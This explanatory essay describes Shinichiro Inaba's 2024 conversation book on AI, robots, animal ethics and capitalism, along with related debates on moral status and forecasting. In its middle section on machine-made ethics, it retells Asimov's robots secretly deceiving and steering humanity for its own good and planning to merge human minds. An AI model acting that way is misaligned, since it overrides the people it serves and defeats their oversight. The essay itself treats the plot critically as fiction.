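# Shinichiro Inaba's "Space, Animals, Capitalism": the conversations on AI, robots and the economic future

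## The book and the people in it

Inaba's *宇宙・動物・資本主義* (in English, *Space, Animals, Capitalism*), published by Shobunsha in May 2024, is a collection of conversations between the Japanese social philosopher Shinichiro Inaba and eighteen scholars, critics and science fiction writers. Its 604 pages contain twelve conversations in four parts, on subjects as varied as animal ethics, artificial intelligence, the novels of Haruki Murakami and the meaning of "neoliberalism", a disputed label for policies and ideas that extend markets and competition. Shobunsha describes the book as Inaba's first collection of this kind and says it offers an overview of his enormous body of work. Shobunsha also calls him a philosopher of a kind that rarely appears. That is advertising, but the claim about breadth is fair, as the list of contents below shows.

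The published conversation, or *taidan*, is an established genre in Japan. Magazines and bookshops bring two or more writers together, and an editor tidies the transcript for print. People in a *taidan* try out thoughts, follow a partner's lead and let things pass that they might dispute on paper, so an opinion from such a book is weaker evidence of a settled position than the same opinion in a monograph. Cataloguers at the National Diet Library, Japan's national library, class the volume with collected essays and lectures in the social sciences, and list Inaba in the name heading as 口述者, a person who delivers a text orally.

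Inaba was born in Tokyo in 1963. He took a first degree in social sciences at Hitotsubashi University, then turned to economics and completed doctoral coursework at the University of Tokyo. He left without the degree, as was common at the time in Japanese graduate schools in the humanities and social sciences. He was an associate professor in the economics faculty at Okayama University and is now a professor in the Faculty of Sociology at Meiji Gakuin University in Tokyo. He calls his field social philosophy. His books include a set of lectures on social ethics and two volumes on the philosophy of work and of capitalism in the age of AI.

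The word "Space" in the title reflects another of Inaba's books, a 2016 introduction to space ethics. Its subtitle, about whether artificial intelligence dreams of space colonies, plays on the title of Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* Ohba (2018), in *稲葉振一郎著『宇宙倫理学入門』*, a review for the journal *社会と倫理* (Society and Ethics), quoted the book's central question of what kind of space development, and above all human settlement, is permissible under today's liberal ethics, which gives priority to individual freedom and rights. Ohba thought the book timely and pointed to private rockets, prospecting for resources in space, the Mars One settlement project, which went bankrupt the next year, and Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send probes to Alpha Centauri, some four light years away. Hirotsugu Ohba later became one of Inaba's partners in the 2024 collection.

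### The preface

Instead of an ordinary preface, Inaba opens with a piece whose title translates as "Affirming a pitch-dark future where no one has walked". The Japanese title begins with *osaki makkura*, literally "pitch-dark ahead", a stock complaint that usually means the prospects are hopeless. Adding "where no one has walked" changes the sense, because the future may then be dark only because it is unexplored, rather than because something terrible lies ahead. The verb, 肯定する, means to affirm or say yes to, which is much stronger than to tolerate. On this reading, Inaba welcomes the future without claiming to foresee it.

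The library's catalogue gives only the title, which isn't enough to tell which dangers Inaba had in mind, whether AI was among them, or why he said yes. The preface itself has not been checked.

### The twelve conversations

Part one is about changing images of human beings and society. Part two covers the ethics of animals, robots and AI, part three the possibilities of the science fiction imagination, and part four culture, politics and capitalism. The titles below are translations.

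| Part | Conversation | Inaba's partners and their fields |
|---|---|---|
| One | 01 What will society look like in the new century? | Takehiro Ohya, philosophy of law |
| One | 02 The future of "the human" / the "human" of the future | Hiromitsu Yoshikawa, writer and editor on science and philosophy |
| One | 03 How far will sociology go? | Masahiko Kishi, sociology |
| Two | 04 What should animal ethics be thinking about now? | Koichi Tagami, philosophy, on Marx and on animal ethics |
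| Two | 05 Ethics created *by* AI: what science fiction envisions | Hirotaka Tobi, science fiction novelist; Yoshimi Yashiro, stem cell research and its place in society; Kazuhito Oyamada, science and technology policy |
| Three | 06 Doing science fiction with scholarship: a new possibility for knowledge? | Hirotaka Osawa, human-agent interaction; Katsuie Shibata and Yuri Matsuzaki, science fiction novelists; Hirotsugu Ohba, international politics and applied ethics |
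| Three | 07 Science fiction and ethics | Satoshi Hase, science fiction novelist; Yoshimi Yashiro again |
| Three | 08 Can thought aim for space? | Toshihiko Miura, philosophy and aesthetics |
| Four | 09 Reading pop culture socially: gender, capitalism, labour | Shintaro Kono, English literature and cultural studies |
| Four | 10 Looking beyond the "neoliberalism" debate | Ryoji Kaneko, labour history and social policy |
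| Four | 11 China, Haruki Murakami and *Attack on Titan* | Kai Kajitani, the Chinese economy |
| Four | 12 Why do we blame "neoliberalism" for anything and everything? | Yuta Araki, independent scholar and literary critic; Toshihiro Yano, critic of literature and music |

Two of these titles lose something in English. The Japanese title of 05 puts quotation marks around the particle that marks the subject of a verb. This emphasizes that AI is making an ethics, whereas the more familiar topic is the ethics people make for AI. The title of 06 turns the noun "SF" into a verb, so that to "SF" scholarship means roughly to process it through SF.

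The heading of part two groups animals, robots and AI, which can be discussed together through the concept of moral status. A being has moral status if others must take its interests or rights into account for its own sake. On most views, kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs at most its owner. Philosophers were asking about the moral status of animals long before anyone seriously asked whether a computer could have the moral status of a dog or a human being.

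### Novelists and researchers

Four of the eighteen partners are novelists rather than scholars: Tobi, Shibata, Matsuzaki and Hase. (Kishi and Miura have also published fiction, alongside academic careers.) All four write science fiction and appear in conversations 05, 06 and 07, where readers would most expect to find AI and robots. Readers therefore have to keep track of who is speaking. A philosopher of animal ethics who makes a claim about suffering has to defend it against the scholarly literature and its critics, whereas a novelist who describes a robot with feelings may be forecasting or may be describing something that would make a good story. In conversation, those two are easy to confuse.

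The novelists have had contact with AI research, however. Hase joined the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and helped draw up the society's ethical standards. Osawa records this in the final report of *想像力のアップデート* (Updating the Imagination), a project on AI and science fiction that the Japan Science and Technology Agency funded from October 2018 to March 2022. Hase was also one of the project's six members, in charge of commissioning stories about future societies. At a convention before the project began, participants discussed his novel *BEATLESS*. They noted that older Japanese robot stories such as *Astro Boy* had used AI much as other writers use aliens, to bring strange values into a human world. *BEATLESS* deals partly with a legal question, the ownership of an AI.

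Shibata's connection is looser. Osawa describes him as a writer whose theme is technology and the folkloric imagination. Osawa chaired a panel on fiction and reality in future society at the AI society's annual conference on 5 June 2019, and he lists Shibata as a panelist. The two had therefore appeared together well before their conversation with Inaba was published.

Osawa's background is in engineering. He was an assistant professor at the University of Tsukuba during the project and is now an associate professor at Keio University. His field, human-agent interaction, studies how people deal with robots and programs that behave like social partners. Keio University's *想像力 ヒューマンエージェントインタラクションとSF* (2025), a profile of his work, describes a robot for a primary school in Tsukuba. A child typed in the name of a favourite book and a short recommendation, and the robot presented the book aloud,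 with facial expressions and gestures that the child could set. Older pupils began of their own accord to teach younger ones how to do it. Osawa calls such a machine a "catalytic" agent because its presence livens up what people do with one another. He remarks that it need not be cleverer than they are, and that slightly less clever is about right.

Osawa's project also analysed 115 AIs from science fiction by their relations with human characters and sorted them into four types: humanlike, machinelike, assistive, and a type that works as part of the facilities around people. Two dimensions, intelligence and humanlikeness, accounted for much of the difference among them. Of Inaba's conversation partners, Osawa has the most direct professional stake in both AI and science fiction.

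### When the conversations took place

A collection published in 2024 may contain much older conversations, and a few years make a large difference with AI. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people outside research had used a machine that could keep up a general conversation. Asking whether a robot might one day discuss its own rights meant speculating about a distant prospect in 2018, but by 2024 it would have been a comment on products in daily use.

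Conversation 06 probably took place on 26 September 2020. Osawa, in the 2020 annual report of *想像力のアップデート*, lists a symposium on that date titled 学問をSFする, the same unusual phrase that heads the conversation in the book. The symposium was part of the twelfth annual meeting of Japan's association for applied philosophy, and about fifty people attended. It was meant to get science fiction writers and researchers talking to each other, which fits a conversation among two novelists, two researchers and Inaba. Osawa gave an invited talk there on science fiction and innovation. The entry does not name Inaba, Shibata, Matsuzaki or Ohba, so the identification is an inference, though the shared title makes a coincidence unlikely. If it is right, the conversation took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT's first version descended from, was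 a few months old and few people had tried it.

The date and place of first publication or performance remain unconfirmed for four of the conversations: 02 (the future of the human), 05 (AI-made ethics), 07 (science fiction and ethics) and 08 (thought and space). Of these, 02 and 08 may touch on AI. All four date from no later than May 2024, when the book was published. Any of them may predate ChatGPT, so if one doesn't mention language models, its date may be the only reason.

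### A reader's first impression

Masashi Takeshita commented on the book at an event on 15 August 2024 at B&B, a bookshop in the Shimokitazawa district of Tokyo. The shop regularly hosts such events, and Shibata had appeared there in March 2019 to discuss games, virtual reality, AI and science fiction. At the time of the 2024 event, Takeshita was in the third year of a doctorate in information science at Hokkaido University. He works on both ethics and natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, which made him well suited to discuss the book. He had measured bias against nonhuman animals in English language models and helped to build a dataset for testing how well AI systems understand morality. He also writes philosophy on the ethics of AI, the moral status of animals and applied utilitarianism.

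Takeshita's (2024) first question for Inaba was what the book's title was meant to do. In the slides for his talk, *自己紹介& 『宇宙・動物・資本主義── 稲葉振一郎対話集』へのコメント*, he observed that space and animals each have a chapter but are rarely mentioned elsewhere. Capitalism comes up in the discussions of neoliberalism but is otherwise mostly implicit. Instead, he kept finding science fiction, in part three and many other chapters, and AI, which has conversation 05 to itself and comes up repeatedly elsewhere.

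This was an impression rather than a count, and the table of contents supports it better for science fiction than for AI. Science fiction appears in the titles of three conversations and one part of the book. AI appears in the title of only one conversation and shares the heading of part two with animals and robots. The claim that AI recurs throughout therefore relies on Takeshita's reading of the whole text. As a specialist, he is likely to notice AI wherever it occurs, but perhaps also a little inclined to find it prominent.

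Takeshita found that the book seldom discussed the kind of AI he works on. Most of the references, he reported, were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans do, or to "strong AI", a philosophers' term for a machine that would really have a mind. The book's fears about AI seemed to him to be mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and the humanlike robots of fiction, whereas most AI researchers worry about systems already in use. He had never read science fiction before, but the book made him curious, and he had started *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem's novel about scientists who cannot make contact with a living ocean.

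## Science fiction and the kind of AI the conversations discuss

Long before the collection appeared, Inaba had worked out why someone who thinks about the future should read science fiction. He gives his reasons in *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点* (The Intersection of Space Ethics, Robot Ethics and Human Enhancement Ethics), an article that grew out of talks to a Kyoto bioethics study group in 2013. The first section, "Science fiction as method", opens by asking why predicting the future fits so badly into ordinary scientific research.

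### Why nobody can calculate the path

Modern scientists often treat what they study as a system that changes over time. They choose the quantities that matter, say x₁ to xₙ, and write differential equations that give each one's rate of change based on the present values of them all. They then predict the system's path by putting in today's values and solving the equations. Few such equations have exact solutions, but Inaba sets that difficulty aside and objects to the list of quantities. In living things and in societies, new elements appear partway through. Some are new, while others existed all along but were too weak to matter. Either way, a system that began with n variables now has n + 1, and the original equations don't include the added one.

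An economist modelling record sales in 1990 might have used the number of shops, the price of discs and teenagers' spending money. The model would have left out internet file sharing, even with better data on teenagers.

A modeller could try to save the method by adding a hidden variable that controls how many other variables there are. Inaba calls this *yaochō*, the Japanese word for a fixed match, because the modeller must already know what is supposed to be unknown. It works only for reconstructing past events, so it is useless for prediction. He therefore gives up on predicting which path the future will take and settles for a rough idea of the space of possibilities (可能性の空間), the range of paths it could take. In practice this means asking which factors might come to matter, without trying to compute how they will combine.

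The argument is strong against exact prediction but weaker against probabilistic forecasts, because a forecaster can reserve some probability for surprises. Inaba does not address this reply.

Inaba admits that most people want to know what will actually happen, and they can't learn that from a space of possibilities. They can't learn it from science fiction either, and he thinks it mostly fruitless to read a novel as a straightforward forecast. But a novelist can describe one interesting point in the space so vividly that it appeals to a reader's everyday senses. Inaba compares this to "SF prototyping", Brian David Johnson's term for using stories in product development at the chipmaker Intel. A good novel also gives readers a feeling for the space around that point. But Inaba thinks scientific inquiry has the comparative advantage in examining the space, and he tries to keep to that kind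 of inquiry in the article.

Inaba's appendix, for example, compares two novels by the Australian writer Greg Egan. In *Permutation City*, people who have died live on as software "Copies". Even the richest run at less than a tenth of the speed of people outside, and they pay for their computing time from investments made while they were alive. In *Diaspora*, software citizens live tens or hundreds of times faster than people with bodies and need nothing from them. Inaba asks what would lie between these worlds, and identifies speed as what separates them. Copies that could keep pace with the people outside could also work for them. He finds one version of this middle world in *廃園の天使* (roughly, Angels of the Abandoned Garden), a series by Hirotaka Tobi, with whom he later talks in conversation 05. Tobi's software characters staff a virtual theme park for flesh-and-blood visitors.

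The method depends on novelists choosing good points, and Inaba's own history of the genre gives some reason to doubt that they do. He writes that until the middle of the twentieth century, stories about humanity's successors typically featured mutants with telepathy or the power to move objects by thought. He traces this fashion to a popular version of Darwinism combined with the spiritualist craze of the late nineteenth century, and calls it largely accidental. A reader in 1950 who used science fiction to find the factors worth watching would have given telepathy too much attention. The genre can also miss important factors. In *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, Inaba (2023) credits Asimov, the American author of the best-known robot stories, with anticipating much of today's machine ethics, but concedes that he probably did not foresee statistical machine learning,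 the technique behind nearly all the AI now in use.

### An ethics that machines make

Inaba talks with science fiction novelists in three of the conversations: 05 on ethics created by AI, 06 on treating scholarship as science fiction, and 07 on science fiction and ethics. None of their contents could be checked, so it is unclear what the speakers argued. However, Inaba's other writing gives a clear idea of what the title of 05 could mean.

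A machine follows an ethics when it applies rules supplied by its designers. Even this may require the machine to be an agent. In a 2017 review of the Japanese textbook *ロボットからの倫理学入門* (An Introduction to Ethics from Robots), the science fiction writer Gengen Kusano reports the book's starting premise that a robot must be an agent to behave morally, and that obeying rules is not enough. The premise covers moral behaviour of any kind. To create an ethics, a machine would also have to arrive at a standard that nobody gave it and let that standard override the ones it was given.

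Asimov's robots eventually do this. Their makers build in three laws: do not harm a human being or let one come to harm, obey human orders, and protect yourself, with the earlier laws taking priority. In the early stories the robots are finished products, and when one behaves strangely, some human has usually miscalculated. The later robots learn, and they begin to ask who counts as a "human being" and what to do when protecting particular people conflicts with protecting the species. Two of them, Daneel and Giskard, discuss these questions and arrive at the "Zeroth Law", which extends the ban on harm to humanity as a whole and ranks above the other three. In Inaba's reading, the robots formulate the rule "independent of human beings".

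The robots' Zeroth Law is hard to describe as merely a consequence of the First Law, because the First Law forbids harm to any individual and the Zeroth Law can permit it when humanity is at stake. Inaba makes the related point that engineers can build constraints into a robot before it leaves the factory, but those constraints cannot be absolute once the robot learns from its own experience. He adds that people get round constraints too. For example, they cannot fly as birds do, but they can fly in aircraft without breaking any law of nature.

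Asimov's plot also shows why such an ethics might alarm the people it is meant to protect. The robots deceive humanity and steer it from behind the scenes, for its own good. Later they decide that their help is making people weak and withdraw, though Daneel keeps watch in secret. Giskard had already seen that "humanity" is an abstraction and that somebody must judge what it covers. After twenty thousand years, Daneel proposes to solve this problem by merging all human beings into a single mind, so that humanity becomes one concrete thing. He leaves the decision to a human, who agrees for reasons that Inaba finds unpersuasive. In effect, Daneel would remake the beings his rule protects to make the rule easier to apply. The story makes the idea of a machine-made ethics intelligible but, as fiction, gives no evidence of how likely such an ethics is.

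Researchers have since taken up the idea under the name Emergent Machine Ethics. *The 3rd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (2025), an online event, describes it as the study of how autonomous ethical systems could emerge in a society that contains AI more intelligent than people. Its organisers want to know how ethics arises from interactions between different kinds of intelligent being, and how to detect agents that deviate from it. The second aim is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as deviation while the ethics is still emerging. The organisers' answer seems to be another of their aims, to form desirable ethical systems jointly with humanity. They have no known connection with Inaba's book.

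### Osawa's use of stories

Osawa, one of the speakers in 06, led a research project on AI and science fiction from 2018. With help from writers, editors and researchers, his team planned to survey past writing for the hopes and fears that people had attached to AI, and to set out how AI, science fiction and society had influenced one another. The same people would then write new "design fiction", stories showing how autonomous systems might enter society and what could go wrong. Osawa hoped to derive a way of designing future societies from the survey and the stories.

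Osawa's next project, "Imagination studies for posthuman society", runs from July 2024 to March 2030 on a budget of about 89 million yen. In the plan, he takes a view of prediction very close to Inaba's. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and developers' pursuit of AGI through large language models. He argues that in such uncertain and potentially catastrophic conditions, people need the ability to weigh possibilities more than a prediction of the future.

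Inaba and Osawa differ over who should do the imagining. Inaba reads finished novels and then reasons about the possibilities around them. Osawa wants schoolchildren, company staff and residents of islands in Japan's Inland Sea to write stories themselves, in workshops with specialists. He plans to use questionnaires and experiments to see what effect this has. His centre at Keio University was also to supervise a contest, run by the Japanese organisation AI Alignment Network, for scenarios of a future society with superintelligence.

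Although Osawa is interested in science fiction, much of the plan concerns AI that people already use. He notes the anger of artists and writers whose work has been used to train generative AI, and asks who should be credited when a machine does part of the writing. The plan came two months after the book, so it doesn't show what he said in conversation 06.

### Takeshita's objection

At the bookshop event in August 2024, Takeshita objected that most of the worries in the book seemed to be about superintelligence and humanlike robots. He traced the worry about superintelligence mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

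He objects that many AI researchers worry instead about the AI of the present and the very near future. He names algorithmic bias and fairness, along with the accountability and transparency of companies' products. A hiring program that marks down women's applications is biased. The program lacks transparency if the company that sells it cannot explain the low marks, and it lacks accountability if nobody has to answer for them. A program doesn't need a mind to cause these problems. Takeshita asks how to think about the gap between these worries and those in the book.

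Takeshita then tried an answer borrowed from Inaba's introduction to space ethics, which Ohba had reviewed. He suggested that the researchers' worries might be short-range and the book's middle- or long-range, so the two groups would be working on different periods of the future. But he was not convinced by this. He said that some people expect superintelligence in the short range, while most technical researchers, himself included, place it in the middle or long range. He wondered whether the distinction was useful here if people disagreed about where superintelligence belonged.

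The division works better for space. The near end of the scale in Inaba's article covers problems that are already practical or that follow directly from present technology and politics, such as orbital debris and arms control. The far end is contact with extraterrestrial intelligence, which might happen at any time or never. Inaba is most interested in the spread of human beings beyond Earth, which lies between the two. His scale thus measures both how soon a problem will arrive and how speculative it is. For space, the more distant problems are mostly also the more speculative ones. A problem involving superintelligence, however, may be close in time and still raise questions without precedent.

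Inaba avoids this difficulty in his 2023 essay on Asimov, where he distinguishes the legal and ethical problems of present machines that exceed human anticipation and understanding, those of autonomous machines with moral status, and the possibility of domination by superior AI. The first category covers part of Takeshita's list, especially transparency. So Inaba was aware of current AI before the collection came out, although he gives it only two sentences in the essay.

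### What shorter forecasts change

Takeshita was speaking in 2024. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, little more than three years after Takeshita's talk. The forecasters disagreed on the date, and some expected superintelligence to take longer, but they presented the scenario as a serious possibility.

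A scenario from one group supports Takeshita's doubt about assigning the present to engineers and the distant future to philosophers, though it doesn't show that he misreported his colleagues in 2024. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, that division can't settle the dispute. Researchers who put off the question because they thought they had decades need a different reason, or an argument that such early dates are wrong.

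Inaba's argument about prediction holds up better than one might expect. "AI 2027" largely does what he asks of science fiction by describing one point in the space of possibilities in vivid detail. It also has an alternative ending with a slowdown, the sort of factor that can enter late and change the outcome. But a date, even a doubtful one, is a claim about the path events will take, and people can make useful claims of that kind without calculating anything. Even a modest chance of superintelligence within a few years would change what a government or a laboratory should prepare for.

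The complaints about bias and accountability hold whether superintelligence comes in 2027 or 2070, because an applicant whom a biased program turns down this year has already been wronged. A forecast also doesn't settle how much attention that applicant's case should get compared with a danger to everyone. That depends on the size of the harms and on what anyone can do about them. The humanlike robots in Takeshita's objection raise the separate question of whether any machine will have interests of its own, which forecasts of AI's abilities don't answer.

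## The moral status of robots, AI and animals

In his article on space, robots and human enhancement, Inaba comes to the moral status of machines by asking who or what could travel far enough to explore the planets of another star. This leads him to consider a robot with a human-level mind, and then to doubt whether it would be permissible to build one.

### From starships to robots

With known technology, a ship might reach a few per cent of the speed of light. At 3 per cent, a trip to a star ten light years away would take about 333 years (10 ÷ 0.03). Unless engineers perfect artificial hibernation or doctors extend life about tenfold, the people who arrive will be distant descendants of those who left. The ship must carry supplies for the whole voyage, fuel to slow down on arrival, and more fuel if anyone is to return. Inaba also sees a social problem. People in a colony near Earth can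 call for help or leave, but a starship's crew can do neither, and they would have to keep to one purpose for about a dozen generations, which no society has ever had to do.

An interstellar voyage would be easier if the travellers were posthumans, descendants or products of humanity whose bodies or minds differ greatly from ours. Inaba thinks posthumans might appear even without starships. Over thousands of years, people in remote colonies within the solar system could adapt to their surroundings until they no longer belonged to one species. He cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of humans engineered to live in a vacuum, who could not meet people from Earth unless one side wore a spacesuit. Inaba also counts robots as posthumans because recent science fiction treats organisms as robots that arose naturally, and minds as software that could run on either.

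A robot probe needs no food and doesn't have to come back. It can be very small, and Inaba thinks a fixed launcher could bring it close to the speed of light. But the probe's controllers can't steer it. Within the solar system, a command takes minutes or hours to arrive. At ten light years, a signal from the probe takes ten years to reach Earth, and the reply takes another ten to get back.

How much the probe must decide for itself depends on what it has to do. Astronomers can learn a good deal about a planetary system from afar, so engineers could program the approach, the orbit and perhaps the landing in advance. Moving around on the surface takes judgement, and dealing with living things takes more, especially if they are intelligent. Before launch, astronomers could probably detect a civilisation that uses radio, but a pre-industrial society might be visible only from close orbit. The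 probe could stay in orbit, report home and wait twenty years for instructions, but not once it has landed and met the inhabitants. Inaba concludes that the best preparation is a robot with an almost completely human intellect.

Inaba then concedes that searches have already made it very unlikely that anyone within a few dozen light years uses radio, and that an ordinary probe can do valuable work on stars and planets. In a later article on the "contact paradox", *「コンタクト・パラドックス」とその同類たち*, he notes that theoretical doubts about contact with extraterrestrials have become influential, though sceptics can say only that contact is extremely improbable. The case for a human-level robot therefore applies mainly to missions sent in the hope of meeting extraterrestrials.

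The argument also has a gap. It establishes what the robot should be able to do, but a machine might negotiate with aliens very well without having any interests that others must respect.

### Artificial persons

Inaba proposes a test under which a machine counts as roughly as intelligent and free as a human if people cannot help treating it as human. He calls such a machine an artificial person (人工人), a made being that has human-level abilities and requires the moral treatment due to a human. He calls biological humans natural persons. He leaves open whether engineers can build an artificial person but sees no reason in principle why they could not.

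The test is practical, since people judge one another's minds by behaviour too. But it measures observers' reactions, so a charming machine with no inner life might pass, while a thoughtful one that doesn't look like a person might fail. The American philosopher David Gunkel has defended a more deliberate version of the idea. In *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か*, a review of Gunkel's *Person, Thing, Robot*, Shimizu (2025) connects his work with a "relational turn", an approach that bases moral status on how people and machines relate to each other. Inaba's test is similar, though he offers it as a way around a difficult question and doesn't defend it as a theory.

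Inaba spends more time on why anyone should make new persons when natural persons already exist. The law has long recognised non-human persons, most obviously corporations, and some legal scholars have considered giving animals legal personality. Inaba distinguishes corporations and animals from artificial persons, which would act for themselves. A corporation can sign a contract only because some human signs it, and an animal with legal personality would likewise need a human to act for it.

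Engineers have a further reason to hesitate before giving robots human minds. Humans already do well at the work that suits a human body, so a useful robot will usually have some other shape. But Inaba takes research on social intelligence to suggest that a robot could acquire and keep a personality only by living among people, which would be easiest with a humanlike body. Giving a human mind to a machine built for the sea floor might therefore leave it isolated. He finds an ingenious solution in Naoki Urasawa's manga *PLUTO*, in which huge combat robots have a second, humanlike body for daily life. He thinks that in reality it would be perfectly rational to make no artificial persons at all.

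### What their makers would owe them

If a company does build robots that are persons, Inaba worries least about the first few prototypes, because their developers would probably raise them with care and keep supporting them. Mass production is harder to defend. A customer who buys a person as property is keeping a slave. The manufacturer could avoid violating the robots' rights by freeing each one on completion, but then no one would pay for them.

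Inaba's argument starts from the need for human-level robots in space exploration, but he denies that this need justifies making them. A space agency may have a good reason to want such an explorer, but it has not shown that it may produce a person for a set purpose and then force that person to carry it out. He adds that the issue is not only cost, because an artificial person has rights that others may not restrict at all, or may restrict only with proper compensation.

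Inaba sees only one way around this problem, which is to take robots on as people take on children. Parents have children partly for support in old age, partly to pass on a family business, and partly out of love. They may encourage a daughter to take over the shop, but they may not compel her. People could likewise keep robots for a limited time, on condition that the robots later go free. Inaba admits that this resembles indentured servitude. In his appendix, he would let owners recover their investment before they release the robot. The comparison with children fails here, since no child has to repay the cost of its birth before it can leave home.

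He also requires consent. Surgeons who rebuilt an adult for life in deep space would need that person's informed agreement, and genetic engineers who designed a child for the job would find their work much harder to justify. The same applies to an artificial person, although it might agree more readily if its mind could move between bodies. A robot designed to long for deep space is a more awkward case, because its consent would be sincere but also manufactured by its makers.

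Inaba doubts that society will produce artificial persons in large numbers, because people who want a child will have one or adopt one. He expects most autonomous robots to stay at about the level of a sheepdog, able to work unsupervised but unable to act as anyone's legal representative or to answer for what they do. He suspects that these robots will be ethically harder to deal with than artificial persons, whom people can simply treat as human. Modern law divides the world into persons and things, and these robots are not quite either. Inaba thinks an ethics for them will have to centre on "care" and "training" rather than rights and duties, as a kind of virtue ethics.

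### Animal ethics with Koichi Tagami

Sheepdog robots make animal ethics directly relevant, and Inaba discusses it with Koichi Tagami in conversation 04. According to Takeshita, they mainly consider what would follow from assuming either animal rights theory or utilitarianism.

Both theories gained influence through a movement that began in Britain and America in the 1970s. Okura and Nakama (2023) explain in *動物倫理学の動物擁護論における二潮流とその相互関係* that its members were reacting to factory farming and animal experiments. They went further than earlier campaigners for kindness to animals by questioning whether language and reason make humans superior.

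Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's interests. *生き物消費の倫理学* (Akitsu, 2011), a lecture at Kyoto University, describes the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's version, which takes pain as the standard and aims at the greatest total of satisfied interests. A pig's pain counts as much as equal pain in a human. Animal rights theorists hold that some animals have rights that no such total can override. The best-known of these theorists, the American philosopher Tom Regan, gave these rights to any "subject of a life", a being with desires, memories and some sense of its own future. Utilitarians and rights theorists often agree, for instance in condemning factory farms. They can disagree about a painful experiment on ten pigs that would save a thousand people, which a utilitarian may have to approve but a rights theorist must reject.

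Both camps use an argument from Singer, which Ikeda (2017) sets out in *反種差別主義 VS 種の合理的配慮*. Singer argues that anyone who says all humans are equal, but that other beings lack moral status because they are not human, is guilty of "speciesism", a prejudice like racism. Equality requires people to consider a being's mental capacities, such as feeling and cognition, and ignore its species. Singer accepts that killing a human born with severe cognitive disabilities is therefore no worse than killing a higher animal whose capacities are equal or greater, a consequence many readers find appalling. Iseda, in *動物福祉と供養の倫理* (The Ethics of Animal Welfare and Memorial Services), says that animal rights theory draws its appeal from earlier human rights movements through the idea of speciesism, and that philosophers have found it very hard to refute.

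Takeshita doesn't report what Inaba and Tagami concluded, or whether Inaba accepted either theory. Judging by their titles, conversations 02 (with Hiromitsu Yoshikawa, on the future of "the human") and 08 (with Toshihiko Miura, on thought and space) may also be relevant to these questions, but their contents have not been checked.

### Reason or suffering

Takeshita asked Inaba directly where he stood, having noticed that Inaba's 2016 introduction to space ethics proposes a moral realism in the manner of Donald Davidson and Joseph Heath. Moral realists hold that moral claims can be true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. This version seemed to Takeshita to be an ethics among rational beings who can talk to each other, which would leave out the animals discussed in conversation 04.

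The two philosophers' work shows why he would think so. Davidson, an American philosopher of language, argued that people can interpret a stranger's words only if they assume that the stranger is largely rational and shares most of their beliefs about the world. He also argued that a creature without language has no beliefs in the full sense. Heath, a Canadian philosopher, treats following social rules as part of practical rationality and ties thought to language, which is itself a rule-governed practice. On a view based on these ideas, moral demands hold between beings who can ask each other for reasons. This is attractive in space ethics because an alien or a robot could qualify however strange its body, although a pig could not.

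No published reply by Inaba has turned up, but his earlier article contains part of an answer. In it, he says that people should not abuse an animal-level robot and should look after its welfare, but need not treat it as having rights in the strict sense, because a being that cannot bear responsibility has no rights. He treats such robots as counterparts of pets and working animals, so the same rule presumably covers the pig. On this evidence, he thinks that suffering gives a being some moral status and that the ability to bear responsibility gives it rights, so he holds neither of the simple views.

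The weak point is the link between rights and responsibility. A newborn baby can't be held responsible for anything, yet nearly everyone thinks babies have rights. Inaba could say that babies will become responsible later, but this doesn't cover humans whose disabilities will always prevent it. He could say that they belong to a species whose members are normally responsible, but Singer attacks this appeal to species. Or he could give up the link, but then the pig would have a claim to rights after all.

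| | Status rests on reason and speech | Status rests on the capacity to suffer | Inaba's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | None for its own sake | Its pain counts as much as equal human pain | Welfare, but no rights |
| Chatbot | Full, if its output is really speech | None, unless it can suffer | Depends on whether people cannot help treating it as human |
| Robot that can reason | Full | None, unless it can suffer | Rights and eventual freedom, if it passes the same test |

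The chatbot is the most difficult case. It produces arguments and answers objections, so it appears to meet the demand for reason and speech better than any animal. Davidson would have hesitated to accept this, because he thought an interpreter has to see how words connect with the things around the speaker, which a conversation by text alone doesn't show. A robot that walks around and talks about what it sees would have satisfied him more easily. If moral status depends instead on feeling pain, neither fluent speech nor a body is enough to establish it. Akitsu asks which beings can feel pain. With a pig, we can at least look at nerves and behaviour that resemble our own. A chatbot has learned from human writing how people describe pain, so its descriptions are poor evidence that it feels any.

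Iseda suggests another starting point, the memorial services that Japanese institutions, including research laboratories, commonly hold for the animals they have killed. Such services are rare abroad, and Iseda finds in them the idea that responsibility arises from the relationship between people and the animals they sacrifice. This idea is closer to Inaba's "care" and "training" than to either theory in conversation 04, and under it the owner of a sheepdog robot would have some duties before anyone had settled whether the robot feels. But it could also excuse people too easily, since a laboratory can hold a service every year without changing its experiments. Iseda warns that a Japanese animal ethics must stand up to criticism from Europe and America.

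### Animals in the long run

Takeshita's other complaint concerns longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. Many longtermists come from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, and both movements draw heavily on utilitarianism. Takeshita observed that the treatment of animals is a grave problem for a utilitarian, yet he found that both movements show little interest in animals, and he showed figures on how effective altruists divide their funding among causes. He thought the neglect was worse in *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, which in his view hardly discusses the long-term problems of animals.

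MacAskill does consider farmed and wild animals when he asks whether the future will be good or bad, so the fairer complaint is that they get too little attention. That complaint is strong. If suffering counts regardless of species, and the future matters because so many beings will live in it, then a forecast that counts only people may leave out most of those beings. Settlers who took livestock farming to other worlds could multiply the number of suffering animals many times. A longtermist who believes that only rational beings have moral status could ignore this, but would first have to defend that belief.

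### Ohba's objections to liberalism

Inaba's case for the rights of artificial persons depends on liberalism, and Ohba questioned that foundation in his 2018 review of the introduction to space ethics. Ohba argues that real liberal states combine liberalism with something else, chiefly nationalism, and that this other element drove space development. Liberalism may even have held space development back. He thinks Inaba should have examined nationalism as well as liberalism.

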